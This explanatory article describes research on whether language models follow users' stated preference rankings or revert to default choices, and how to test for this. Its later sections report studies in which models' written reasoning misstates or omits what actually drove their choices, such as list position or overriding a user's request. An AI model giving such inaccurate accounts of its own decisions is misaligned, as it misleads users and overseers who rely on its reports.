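# How language models apply user-stated preference rankings that contradict their defaults

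## Stated rankings, default preferences and heuristic substitution

Companies now build shopping assistants and booking agents on large language models. People who delegate a purchase to one often say what matters most to them, such as price before comfort or location before everything else. A *stated ranking* is an order of importance that the user gives in words. The model also has *default preferences*, the choices it tends to make when the user has stated no preference. Usually both lead to the same option. When they do not, the model may follow the user's ranking or its own defaults.

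Suppose a user needs a hotel room for one night and has two options. Hotel A costs $90 and has a guest rating of 3.6 out of 5, while Hotel B costs $140 and has a rating of 4.6. The user says that price comes before rating. Under that ranking, A is the right choice because it is cheaper, regardless of the ratings. A typical customer with no stated priorities would probably choose B because the extra rating point seems worth $50.

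"Probably" is needed here because estimates of what people pay for higher ratings vary widely. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how models book hotels, collects the published estimates. One of them, based on browsing and booking records from a US travel site, puts the value of a rating above 4.5 over one below 4 at $99 a night, about twice the price gap between A and B. Estimates from studies of how review scores affect posted hotel prices are much lower, roughly $2 to $22 for one point on a ten-point scale when the room costs $250. Hotels A and B are two such points apart, so on those figures many customers would choose A even without a ranking. Travellers also differ in how much they care about price, which made essentially no difference to 28% of those in one tourist dataset that Kireyev reanalyses.

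In a test of a language model, the model's own default matters more than the human average. A stated ranking is *contrary* if it selects a different option from the default, and *congruent* if it selects the same one. If a model would normally book B, and still books B after the user ranks price first even though another option is cheaper, that is *reversion*.

### Tolerating a low rating and wanting one

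The user who should get hotel A "prefers the cheaper, worse-rated option", which can mean two different things. A traveller who will spend only six hours in the room before an early flight might prefer to save $50. This traveller tolerates the low rating but would choose a better-rated hotel at the same price. This is *reweighting*, in which the user still prefers lower prices and higher ratings but changes how much each one matters. A reporter writing about badly run hotels needs to stay in one, and so prefers a low rating. This is a *reversal*. The distinction is this reference's own, and the studies it draws on do not use these names.

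The choice between hotels A and B does not distinguish the two users, because both should get A. If B cost $90, like A, but had a rating of 4.6, the traveller should get B and the reporter should still get A. A model that treated the traveller as someone who likes cheap, bad hotels would wrongly recommend A.

Reversal seems to be the harder request for a model because people rarely recommend a hotel for its poor reviews, but this is untested. Experiments occasionally include such preferences. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe simulated airline customers, some of whom prefer longer flights, although the model has to infer this from the customer's past choices.

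### Strict orders, weights and limits

"Price before rating" is also less precise than it sounds. Read as a strict order, it means that the model should compare prices first and use ratings only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. Under a strict order, a saving of one dollar outweighs any difference in rating, and few people who say "price first" can mean that. Numerical weights let a large advantage in rating make up for a small disadvantage in price. A hard limit, such as "no more than $150", removes options but doesn't specify how to choose among the rest.

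The difference shows when we add a third hotel, Hotel C, which costs $105 and has a rating of 4.2. In this example, the weighted score puts each attribute on a scale from 0 (the worst value on the list) to 1 (the best), then counts price for 60% and rating for 40%.

| Hotel | Price | Rating | Price score | Rating score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
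| B | $140 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| C | $105 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The strict order selects A and the weights select C. All three hotels are within the $150 limit, and a user who wants the best-rated one within that limit should get B. If the user gives only the limit, the model's default determines which of the three it picks. Kireyev points out that this is normal for a booking agent, since a budget cap or a minimum star rating typically leaves several qualifying listings.

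Which hotel wins depends on the weight given to price. If that weight is *w*, A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w* and C scores 0.6 + 0.1*w*. Hotel A wins when *w* is above two thirds, C wins when it is between about 0.36 and two thirds, and B wins only when it is below about 0.36. If a user means only that "price counts for over half", either A or C could be a proper choice, but B is hard to defend on either reading. A tester who marked C as a failure could therefore be counting a reasonable interpretation as an error.

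Even that depends on which hotels are on the list. Adding a hotel at $400 with a rating of 4.0, which nobody in this example would book, widens the price scale so much that A, B and C all look cheap, and the same 60/40 weights now select B. The weights made a rating point worth about $33 before the expensive hotel was added and about $207 afterwards. A user can avoid the problem by saying what a rating point is worth in dollars, but hardly anyone talks that way. Most of these difficulties disappear when only A and B are on offer, since the strict order and any price weight above one half both select A, and this is a good reason to start from a two-option case.

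### Where default preferences come from

A language model's default preferences among hotels most likely come from its training text, since developers do not normally specify them. That text contains many comparisons, recommendations and complaints. A model that predicts it well will tend to reproduce what people usually say about hotels, including which ones they recommend.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, offers this kind of explanation for a different error. Models recommend walking to a nearby destination even in puzzles where an object, such as a car in need of repair, has to be taken there too. The paper attributes this to the fact that walking to a nearby place is sensible in most situations people write about. Average accuracy on these puzzles was 40%. The explanation fits the errors, but it is inferred from the models' answers, and nobody traced those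 answers to particular training text.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, apply a similar idea to purchases. They argue that models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data and lose the variety of human preferences. They also note that the leading models have similar designs and share much of their training text, which could make their choices more alike. Their paper is conceptual and draws on other people's findings rather than new experiments. Their argument also cannot fully explain models' choices, because Kireyev found that price sensitivity differs more than tenfold between models, with large differences even within one developer's model family.

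A later stage of training may add other defaults. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Any quirk in the preference model can pass into the language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolated one suspect feature at a time. Across the features, the preference model disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The features correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (r = +0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (r = −0.12), so training had amplified small accidental patterns in the data into preferences the raters did not share.

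That work is about the style of answers. The same process could plausibly affect recommendations, for instance if raters with no special need for a cheap room favour answers that recommend the well-reviewed hotel, but the study did not test this.

### Answering a different question

A model that books B after the user has put price first may have missed the instruction, but psychology suggests another possibility. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2012; first published 2002) proposed that many errors of human judgement come from *attribute substitution*. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), explains that a person who has to assess one attribute, the target attribute, instead assesses a related one that comes more readily to mind. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect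 report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. Kahneman says such people "offer a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked".

Kahneman's best evidence for substitution is an experiment he and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, and they gave the third group reasons to distrust it. Sound statistical reasoning should therefore have favoured the popular fields, contrary to the resemblance ranking. Instead, the third group's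 ranking was almost identical to the resemblance ranking, with a correlation of 0.97, although these students knew enough statistics to do better. According to Kahneman, people who substitute one question for another do not notice that they have done so.

The hotel case has the same structure. The target question is which hotel this user's ranking selects, and the substitute is which hotel people usually prefer. Here, *heuristic substitution* means answering the substitute instead of the target. Kahneman's criterion for the easier question is which one comes to mind first, so the substitute can count as easier even though the target only requires comparing $90 with $140.

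Only the pattern of behaviour in Kahneman's account of substitution applies to language models. The account also includes a fast intuitive system, a slower one that monitors it loosely, and a person who is unaware of having switched questions. A hotel booking does not show that a model has any of these, but an observer can check whether the model's answers follow the question the user asked or the more usual one.

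*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which explicitly limits its claims to behaviour, gives a clear example of heuristic substitution. The researchers told models that a car needed washing and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Six of the seven models whose internal probabilities they measured favoured walking in every phrasing, although the car has to be there. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance along much the same curve for both errands. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so the models treated it as one more consideration when it should have settled the matter. The researchers left that need unstated,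 whereas the hotel user says outright that price comes first. A model would probably do better with an explicit ranking, and the car wash results show only that a familiar cue can outweigh what a question requires.

Kahneman also considers a rival interpretation, that people may answer the question as they understood it. He concedes that it is not unreasonable to hear a question about a basketball team's chances as one about its relative strength. Similarly, a model that picks hotel C after being told "price before rating" may have treated the ranking as a set of weights, in which case we need not suppose that it answered a different question. This interpretation is much less plausible for a model that books hotel B.

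### Why typical users hide the problem

A model can ignore stated rankings and still appear to follow them if most users want what it would have chosen anyway. Suppose that 95 users in 100 give rankings that match the model's defaults. A model that discards every ranking still satisfies all 95, so a company that measures satisfaction will see a very good result. The failures all fall on the other five, who had the most reason to state their preferences. There is some evidence that users with unusual preferences do fare worse. Reusens and colleagues cite work in which models followed assigned preferences less reliably when the preferences were uncommon.

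Li and colleagues similarly point out that a model can pass the car wash test, where the right answer is "drive", because it favours driving in general. This seems to explain the one model in their distance experiment that mostly chose driving. It only weakly preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so the added influence of the car was enough to change its choice.

The hotel example carries the same risk, because some models may favor A by default. Van Steenkiste and Linzen remark that models without specific training often fall back on simple rules such as "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". For a model with that habit, "price before rating" is a congruent ranking, so booking A doesn't show that it used the ranking. The contrary ranking would be "rating before price", and reversion would mean booking the $90 room for a user who put rating first. Whether a ranking is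 contrary therefore depends on the model, so a tester has to find out what that model books when the user states no preference.

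## How to test whether the stated ranking decided the choice

A tester cannot tell from a single booking whether a model followed the user's ranking, because some models may book the cheapest room for everyone. The tester has to change the ranking, keep everything else the same, and check whether the choice changes.

Much of the method already exists. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models pick one of five invented hotels, thousands of times. They randomised each hotel's price, rating and place in the list, among other things, so they could estimate how much each one affected the models' choices. The study's travellers described themselves in a sentence or two (such as a family watching its budget) but did not rank their preferences, so the method is more useful here than the results.

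### Building the test

The tester first needs to measure the model's default by having it book either hotel A or hotel B, with a neutral sentence in place of the ranking. Baig and colleagues ran a version of this test in which neutral text replaced the traveller's description. The tester should repeat the measurement for every model and every pair of hotels, because a model that books B at $140 might well book A if B cost $240.

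Next, the model chooses between the same two hotels under opposite rankings, "price comes before rating" and "rating comes before price". One ranking contradicts the model's default and the other matches it, whatever the default is. A model that ignores the ranking will give the same answer both times and be right exactly once. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly had shopping agents choose between two products for a user "on a tight budget" or for one "willing to pay more for a better product". Those descriptions are vaguer than rankings, so it is less clear which product is right.

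Half the trials should list A first and half B first. In the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues found that models recommended a hotel 2 to 4 percentage points less often on average when it was not at the top of the list, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points. Models can also favor the option listed second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of experiments in which models chose between two texts, reports that the share of first-listed choices ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. Pairs are safer than long lists because *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favor early positions more as the number of options grows.

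The tester should also vary the wording. "Price comes first", "price matters most to me" and "I care about price, then rating" might not have the same effect, even though A ranks above B under all three. Baig and colleagues tried nine phrasings of the request and found that the effect of each attribute varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points across phrasings. But none of the nine contained a ranking, so the tester can't assume that rankings are equally robust to rewording.

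When Baig and colleagues gave eleven of the models the same hotel sets five times each, eight models almost always repeated their first answer. Asking such a model 100 times about hotels A and B reveals little more than asking once, so the percentages have to come from many different pairs in which one hotel is cheaper and the other is better rated.

Finally, the tester checks that the model can repeat the ranking, for example by asking whether the user put price or rating first. This question belongs after the choice, or in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it beforehand might lead the model to use a ranking it would otherwise have neglected. A correct answer shows that the ranking wasn't lost, but it doesn't guarantee a correct booking. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but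 failed to act on it. Most of those failures came from misunderstanding what the preference implied, so it also helps to ask the model which hotel is cheaper.

### Separating the default from the ranking

Suppose a tester runs these conditions on one model and gets the results below. The numbers are invented, and B is the better-rated, more expensive hotel in each pair.

| Condition | Model picks B | Ranking selects | Model follows ranking |
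|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 84% | – | – |
| Rating first | 97% | B | 97% |
| Price first | 45% | A | 55% |

Average accuracy over the two rankings is 76%, but nearly all the errors occur with users who rank price first. For these users, the model reverts to its default 45% of the time.

A simple choice model, meaning a statistical model that estimates from many choices what drives them, separates the two influences:

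logit P(B) = *d* + *r* × *s*

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking B, so it is zero when A and B are equally likely and positive when B is more likely. The term *s* is +1 when the user puts rating first, −1 when the user puts price first, and 0 when there is no ranking. The term *d* measures the effect of the default, and *r* measures the effect of the ranking.

Under "rating first" the odds of B are 97 to 3, so the logit, *d* + *r*, is 3.48. Under "price first" the odds are 45 to 55, so *d* − *r* = −0.20. Solving the two equations gives a *d* of about 1.64 and an *r* of about 1.84. The no-ranking condition, where *s* is 0, provides a check. The formula predicts that the model picks B 84% of the time, which matches the table. A mismatch in real data would mean that one ranking shifts the logit more than the other, and the tester would have to report the two effects separately.

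When the ranking contradicts the default, the two pulls oppose each other and the logit is *d* − *r*. The model picks A more than half the time only if *r* exceeds *d*, which makes the logit negative. (If the default is A, *d* is negative and *r* has to exceed its absolute value.) Here *r* exceeds *d* by just 0.20, so the model follows "price first" only 55% of the time. To cut reversion to 5%, *r* would have to rise to about 4.6, two and a half times its current value.

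A second model with no default (*d* = 0) and an *r* of 1.15 follows either ranking 76% of the time, so average accuracy can't distinguish it from the first model, which also averages 76%. Yet the second model is less influenced by the ranking, and does better with contrary rankings only because it has no default to overcome.

The value of *d* depends on both the model and the set of hotels, and will shrink if B becomes much more expensive. Logit coefficients also depend on how random a model's choices are, as Baig and colleagues point out, so a *d* of 1.64 in one model is not comparable with a *d* of 1.64 in another. The ratio of *r* to *d*, 1.12 here, should be safer to compare. In the hotel experiment, the ratio of the rating effect to the price effect was almost the same whether the researchers set the models to answer with some randomness (−1.07) or none (−1.06).

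The 45% may reflect list order rather than reversion. If the tester balanced the order, a model that took whichever hotel came first in 90% of pairs, and hotel A in the rest, would also pick B 45% of the time. Balancing stops list position from favouring either hotel, but as *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) notes, it leaves order-sensitive models with scores closer to 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* separates the comparisons a model decided the same way in both orders from those it decided by position. Position decided about four in ten comparisons in the runs that allowed the check. For hotels, only the pairs in which the model picks B in both orders are good evidence of reversion.

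With 100 independent pairs, a measured 45% is compatible with a true figure of about 35% to 55%, so the tester could not tell whether *r* exceeds *d*. Distinguishing 45% from 50% takes nearly 400 pairs. Rewordings of the same pair don't count towards that number, because the model is likely to answer them similarly.

### Controls for different failures

A model that books B against the ranking may have a strong default, or it may be unable to apply any ranking. Invented attributes help distinguish these explanations. The user might say that hotels have a "dorin" and a "mavel" score, that higher is better on both, and that dorin comes first. One hotel has a dorin of 7 and a mavel of 3, and the other has a dorin of 2 and a mavel of 9. People have no usual preference between dorin and mavel, so *d* should be close to zero. If the model chooses correctly here but fails on price and rating, it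 can apply a ranking and the familiar attributes are interfering. If it fails on both, the problem may have nothing to do with defaults.

Even nonsense words are not perfectly neutral. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have strong, reproducible preferences about features such as a word's length, sound and place in the alphabet. Baig and colleagues chose 40 hotel names for their lack of connotations, but the names still had a small but statistically clear effect on the choices. Testers can correct for this by shuffling the labels so that dorin comes first in half the trials and mavel in the other half.

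Options that tie on the user's first-ranked attribute show whether the model uses the second. Suppose a user ranks price first and rating second, and A and B both cost $90 but B is rated higher. The model should pick B. If it picks A, it may have mistaken the user's willingness to accept a low rating for a preference for one.

To test whether a model follows a reversed preference, the tester needs a pair in which one hotel is better on every attribute in the usual sense, such as $80 with a rating of 4.6 against $90 with a rating of 3.6. A reporter who needs a badly rated hotel, and says that a low rating comes before everything else, should get the $90 one. No reweighting of the usual preferences could produce that choice. The pair can't show how much weight the model gives to price or rating, because a user who puts either one first in the usual sense should get the $80 hotel.

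These cases also catch models that follow a fixed rule and happen to do well. The table compares three such rules.

| Hotels and ranking | Right choice | Always cheapest | Always best rated | First-named attribute only, usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, price first | A | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A or B, rating first | B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Both $90, price first | The 4.6 hotel | Guess | Right | Guess |
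| $80 and 4.6, or $90 and 3.6; low rating first | The $90 hotel | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If every trial on pairs like A and B uses a ranking that puts price first, the rule "always take the cheapest" will get a perfect score. If price comes first in 80% of the trials, the rule will score 80%. It would look better than the invented model above, even though that model at least responds to what the user says.

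Real benchmarks have given credit to systems that ignore the input. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), the rule "always pick item A" scores 95.6%, because whoever prepared the pairs had usually put the preferred item in that slot. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because doing nothing is correct whenever the right response is to refuse a request.

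A method could score well on some recommendation tests without using any information about individual taste. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* that plain averages of a user's past ratings, or of everyone's ratings of an item, predicted Amazon ratings as well as or better than personalised methods built on language models. In their benchmark, models rank people who bought the same item by how much each person liked it relative to their own average rating. The best of 19 models reached an average rank correlation of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This task is harder than reading a stated ranking, because the models had to infer preferences from purchase histories. Still, the result for plain averages is a good reason to try simple rules on any test before running a model.

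### Random preferences as a baseline

If a test shows each pair under opposite rankings, a model that ignores the user's ranking always gets half the answers right. The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026, *APM*) applies the same principle to preferences about writing style, such as whether a user likes persuasive or casual answers.

Each simulated user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, that shows in the wording of their messages. A random table of numbers, *C*, links traits to preferences, so enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. Stereotypes about enthusiastic people therefore don't help, and a personalisation method can do well only by learning the links from training feedback and recognising the trait in a user's past messages.

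A second language model, the judge, rates how persuasive, casual and so on each answer is. The benchmark multiplies each rating by the user's preference for that property, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all *i* and *j* of *C<sub>ji</sub>* × *a<sub>i</sub>* × *J<sub>j</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is +1 if the user has trait *i*, −1 if the user has its opposite, and 0 if the user has neither. *J<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's rating for property *j*, and *C<sub>ji</sub>* is the random link between trait *i* and property *j*.

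Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history scores zero on average, whatever the judge's biases. The proof takes three steps:

1. The score is a sum, so its average is the sum of the averages of its terms. It is enough to show that each term averages zero.
2. The researchers draw *C* independently of the user, the question and the answer. The average of each term therefore splits into the average of *C<sub>ji</sub>* times the average of *a<sub>i</sub>* × *J<sub>j</sub>*.
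3. Each link is as likely to be positive as negative, so *C<sub>ji</sub>* averages zero. Zero times anything is zero, and so is the sum.

For example, suppose the judge gives an answer 8 for persuasiveness. With an enthusiastic user, the answer earns +8 in runs where such users like persuasion and −8 in runs where they dislike it. These cases are equally likely, so the answer's score averages zero. It would still average zero if the judge overrated persuasive answers and gave it a 10. A second theorem shows that, if any set of user preferences is as likely as its exact opposite, an answer that ignores the user beats another such answer exactly half the time, counting ties as half a win.

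The guarantee applies to the average over many random tables, so a model can still do well on one of them by chance. Spohn and colleagues used ten tables, and their unpersonalised control came out close to even, with 1.04 wins per loss for one model and 1.01 for the other.

Judges need this kind of correction. The researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's average personalisation rating rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10 when it had no user profile to check against. When half the style ratings were randomly reversed, as in the benchmark, the score only moved from 5.52 to 5.42, close to the neutral midpoint of 5.5.

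The main results compare each method's answers with ordinary, unpersonalised ones. The best method was routing, in which a small classifier predicts the user's strongest preference from past messages and turns it into an instruction such as "be persuasive". With Qwen-3.5-27B, routing won 1.79 times for every loss, or for about 64% of users, excluding ties. Showing the model what similar users had liked gave a ratio of only about 1.17, and made no difference with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Routing's ratio rose from 1.52 with one past conversation to 2.21 with four. When the researchers gave Qwen the user's true strongest preference, the ratio was 2.88, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted.

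These scores don't transfer to stated rankings, because the simulated users' preferences are about style and the users never state them. Giving the model the user's true preference is the closest match to a stated ranking, but even then a loss doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the instruction. Many questions leave little room for style, and an ordinary answer sometimes suits the user by chance.

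The design does transfer, because the tester can draw at random, for each trial, which attribute comes first and whether the user wants more or less of it. A model that ignores the ranking will then be right half the time, whatever its default. A score above 50% shows only that the ranking had some influence. The invented model with 76% accuracy would pass, yet it reverts to its default for 45% of the users who put price first. The tester also has to report results for contrary and congruent rankings separately.

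### What choices cannot show

A large *r* shows that the ranking changed the choice, but not how. A model that books A may have compared $90 with $140, or it may have associated "price first" with budget travellers and looked for a typical budget hotel. The tied-price control would detect some versions of that shortcut, but each control rules out only the explanations the tester has thought of.

Reversion to the default is similarly ambiguous. A model may book B because it simply picks what people usually prefer, or because it registers the user's ranking but overrules it on the grounds that most guests regret staying in a 3.6-rated hotel. Forcing a choice between two hotels also hides whether the model would have asked the user how much worse a hotel they would accept.

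A model's explanation is weak evidence of what decided its choice, whether it gives a reason with its answer or writes out its reasoning beforehand. Baig and colleagues asked models for a reason with every booking and compared how often they mentioned each attribute with how much it affected their choices. The two measures ranked the attributes in a broadly similar order, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model. But models mentioned list position in at most 0.7% of reasons, although it affected choices more than chain membership, which one model cited in up to 55% of its reasons.

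Written reasoning can also be wrong about what caused a choice. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find out what drove a model's behaviour. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B for a story about two shows from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning said that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the count fell to 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews similar cases with older models, including one in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and never mentioned it.

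Another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples is closer to a contrary ranking. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers substituted a fictional name, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 responses, which shows that the model's knowledge of Wilson had overridden the request. Readers could not have learned this from the model's reasoning, which did not discuss how to portray Wilson in 27 of the 30 original responses.

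Models can also give different accounts of the same kind of failure. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models sometimes departed from a source text they had to stay faithful to. Claude Sonnet's reasoning usually argued first that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o's typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. A model that books B might likewise argue that a rating point is worth $50, or might not mention the ranking at all. The argument would be more informative, but it could still be a justification for a choice the default had already determined.

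Models' self-reports are still somewhat informative. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, each with random positive or negative weights on five attributes, so one person might want a small flat with low ceilings. The researchers estimated the weights the models used by looking at new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations how much each attribute counted. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50, and further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to about 0.75. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them by common sense. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 30% of the variation in the weights, which is too little to show what decided a single booking.

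A model's written reason is more useful as a prediction to test. If the model says it booked B because B's rating was much higher, the tester can narrow the gap between the ratings and see whether the choice changes. Examining the model's internal activity is not yet a good substitute for such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that describe this activity, and none made it easier to predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour, compared with reading the conversation alone.

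## Working out a choice from preferences given in the prompt

To choose on a user's behalf, a model has to read the preferences correctly, score each option by them, and name the option with the best score. For the user who counts price for 60% and rating for 40%, it has to arrive at those two weights, calculate scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.66 for hotels A, B and C, and answer C. If it books hotel B against the user's ranking, a tester still has to find out which step went wrong.

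A mistake at any step can lead to the same wrong booking. The model might read "price first" as a mild interest in price, or understand the phrase but judge the hotels by another standard. It might also score all three hotels correctly and still recommend the best-rated one. Language models don't necessarily go through these steps in order, or at all. But a tester can ask the model to report the user's preferences separately from its choice, or supply the correct preferences and see whether it chooses correctly.

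### Flights for 624 simulated users

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did both in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the full study behind the airline customer example that van Steenkiste and Linzen describe. A model acts as a booking assistant for one simulated user over five rounds. In each round, it is given the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight was right. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it the answers. Guessing on this test would be right 33% of the time.

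Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A negative weight means that the user wants less of the feature, and a positive weight means that the user wants more. That allows 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who cares about nothing. The researchers rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a user's score for a flight is a simple sum:

score = *w*<sub>time</sub> × time + *w*<sub>duration</sub> × duration + *w*<sub>stops</sub> × stops + *w*<sub>price</sub> × price

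Suppose a user has a weight of −1 for price, 0.5 for duration and 0 for the rest. A flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.3 scores −0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05. A flight with a price of 0.3 and a duration of 0.9 scores −0.3 + 0.45 = 0.15. This user therefore prefers the second flight, which costs a little more and takes much longer.

Reversed preferences are common in the experiment because every combination of weights occurs equally often. Of the 624 users, 250 prefer more expensive flights, and 490 have at least one of three reversed preferences: for higher prices, longer flights or more stops.

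The researchers compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely, eliminates those that conflict with the user's choices, and recommends a flight using the average of the remaining sets. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

The language models did much worse, and most barely improved after the first round. After five rounds, the eight models' accuracy ranged from 37% for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to 58% for Llama 3 70B. Human volunteers who played the assistant for 48 of the users reached 47%.

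These figures don't show which step failed, because the users never stated their preferences and a model that chose badly may not have worked out what the user wanted. The researchers also asked each model about the user, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" An ordinary program then used the model's answers to score the flights. For Gemma, this method was right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for its own recommendations. The two methods picked the same flight in only 46% of cases, so Gemma's answers contained information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

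### Supplying the preferences

In the condition closest to a stated ranking, the researchers wrote the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences into the prompt, so Gemma no longer had to infer them from past choices. The table compares this condition with the original task and two other variations.

| What Gemma 2 9B received | Gemma's own choice | Choice computed from its answers about the user |
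|---|---|---|
| Past choices only | 37% | 48% |
| Past choices and an instruction to reason step by step | 39% | 46% |
| Its own estimate of the preferences, written out | 38% | 53% |
| The Bayesian Assistant's estimate, written out | 38% | 62% |

The supplied estimate made Gemma's answers about the user much more useful but had almost no effect on which flights it recommended. The Bayesian Assistant gets 81% of its recommendations right using the same estimate, so a program that scored the flights by the supplied numbers should have done about as well. Scoring them by Gemma's restatement of those numbers gave the right flight only 62% of the time, which suggests that Gemma lost some of the information when reading it. Gemma's own choices were right 38% of the time, close to guessing, so it made hardly any use of the information it could restate.

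The experiment does not separate errors in scoring the flights from errors in naming the best one, since Gemma never had to write down a score for each flight. Gemma's errors are unlikely to come from trouble turning "4 hr 24 min" into a quantity it could compare, because its choices were no better when Qiu and colleagues replaced the descriptions with numbers from 0 to 1 in the original task.

Other models' choices also differ from what they report. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its choices 61% of the time, although some of the mismatches were close calls between attributes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences estimated from those choices described the models' behavior substantially better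 than their stated preferences did. In both papers, the models were reporting on their own decisions, whereas Gemma was reporting on somebody else's preferences.

There are good reasons not to generalise from the 38%. Gemma received a list of twenty percentages, five for each feature, such as a 97.6% probability that the user had no strong preference about departure time. Travellers don't describe their preferences this way. The prompt presented the list as something the model itself had said, while the opening instructions still told it to figure out the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have presented the preferences in the best way. They also ran this condition on only one small model from 2024, and there appears to be no published repeat on a current reasoning model. The result shows that a model can restate a user's preferences fairly well and still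 not choose by them, but a plain statement such as "price comes first" might have worked better even with Gemma.

The step-by-step instruction leaves a similar gap in the evidence. The researchers told Gemma to estimate each preference and then use the estimates to choose, and accuracy rose by only two points. But Gemma had to infer the preferences in that test. The researchers did not try step-by-step reasoning with supplied preferences, so we can't tell whether writing out the scores would have corrected its choices.

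### Typical and unusual users

Random errors would produce an accuracy close to 38%, so that figure alone doesn't show that Gemma reverted to a default. Evidence of a default comes from comparing users. Qiu and colleagues prompted Gemma to predict a user's preferences before showing it any choices, and measured how far each simulated user's weights were from those predictions. In the original task, Gemma's accuracy after five rounds fell by 10.46 percentage points for each unit of distance, on a scale from 0 to about 2.

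Distance is only a rough measure of how unusual a user is. When asked what users prefer, Gemma mostly answered that they have no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops, and those answers may not match the assumptions behind its recommendations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were closer to a typical traveller's preferences for cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, but the researchers ran the distance analysis only on versions of Gemma.

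The results with human users are easier to interpret. The researchers recruited 500 people, who rated their preferences and then chose flights in five rounds while the models predicted their choices. The untrained models did surprisingly well after a single round but did not improve as they saw more choices. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a model could do well by assuming that everyone wanted them.

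To check this explanation, the researchers looked only at the simulated users whose weights matched preferences that the human participants had reported. Gemma's accuracy with this group was about 60%, compared with 37% across all 624 simulated users. Human inconsistency can't explain this difference because simulated users always choose according to their weights. Gemma also didn't adapt to the human participants. Its accuracy, measured against the right flights computed from their stated preferences, was highest at the start and declined as it received more information.

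Even the participants' own choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time, although the instructions asked them to stick to those ratings. To test whether a model follows a stated ranking, testers should therefore work out the right answer from the ranking itself rather than from the option the user later picks, which may reflect something the user never said.

### Training models to choose by preferences

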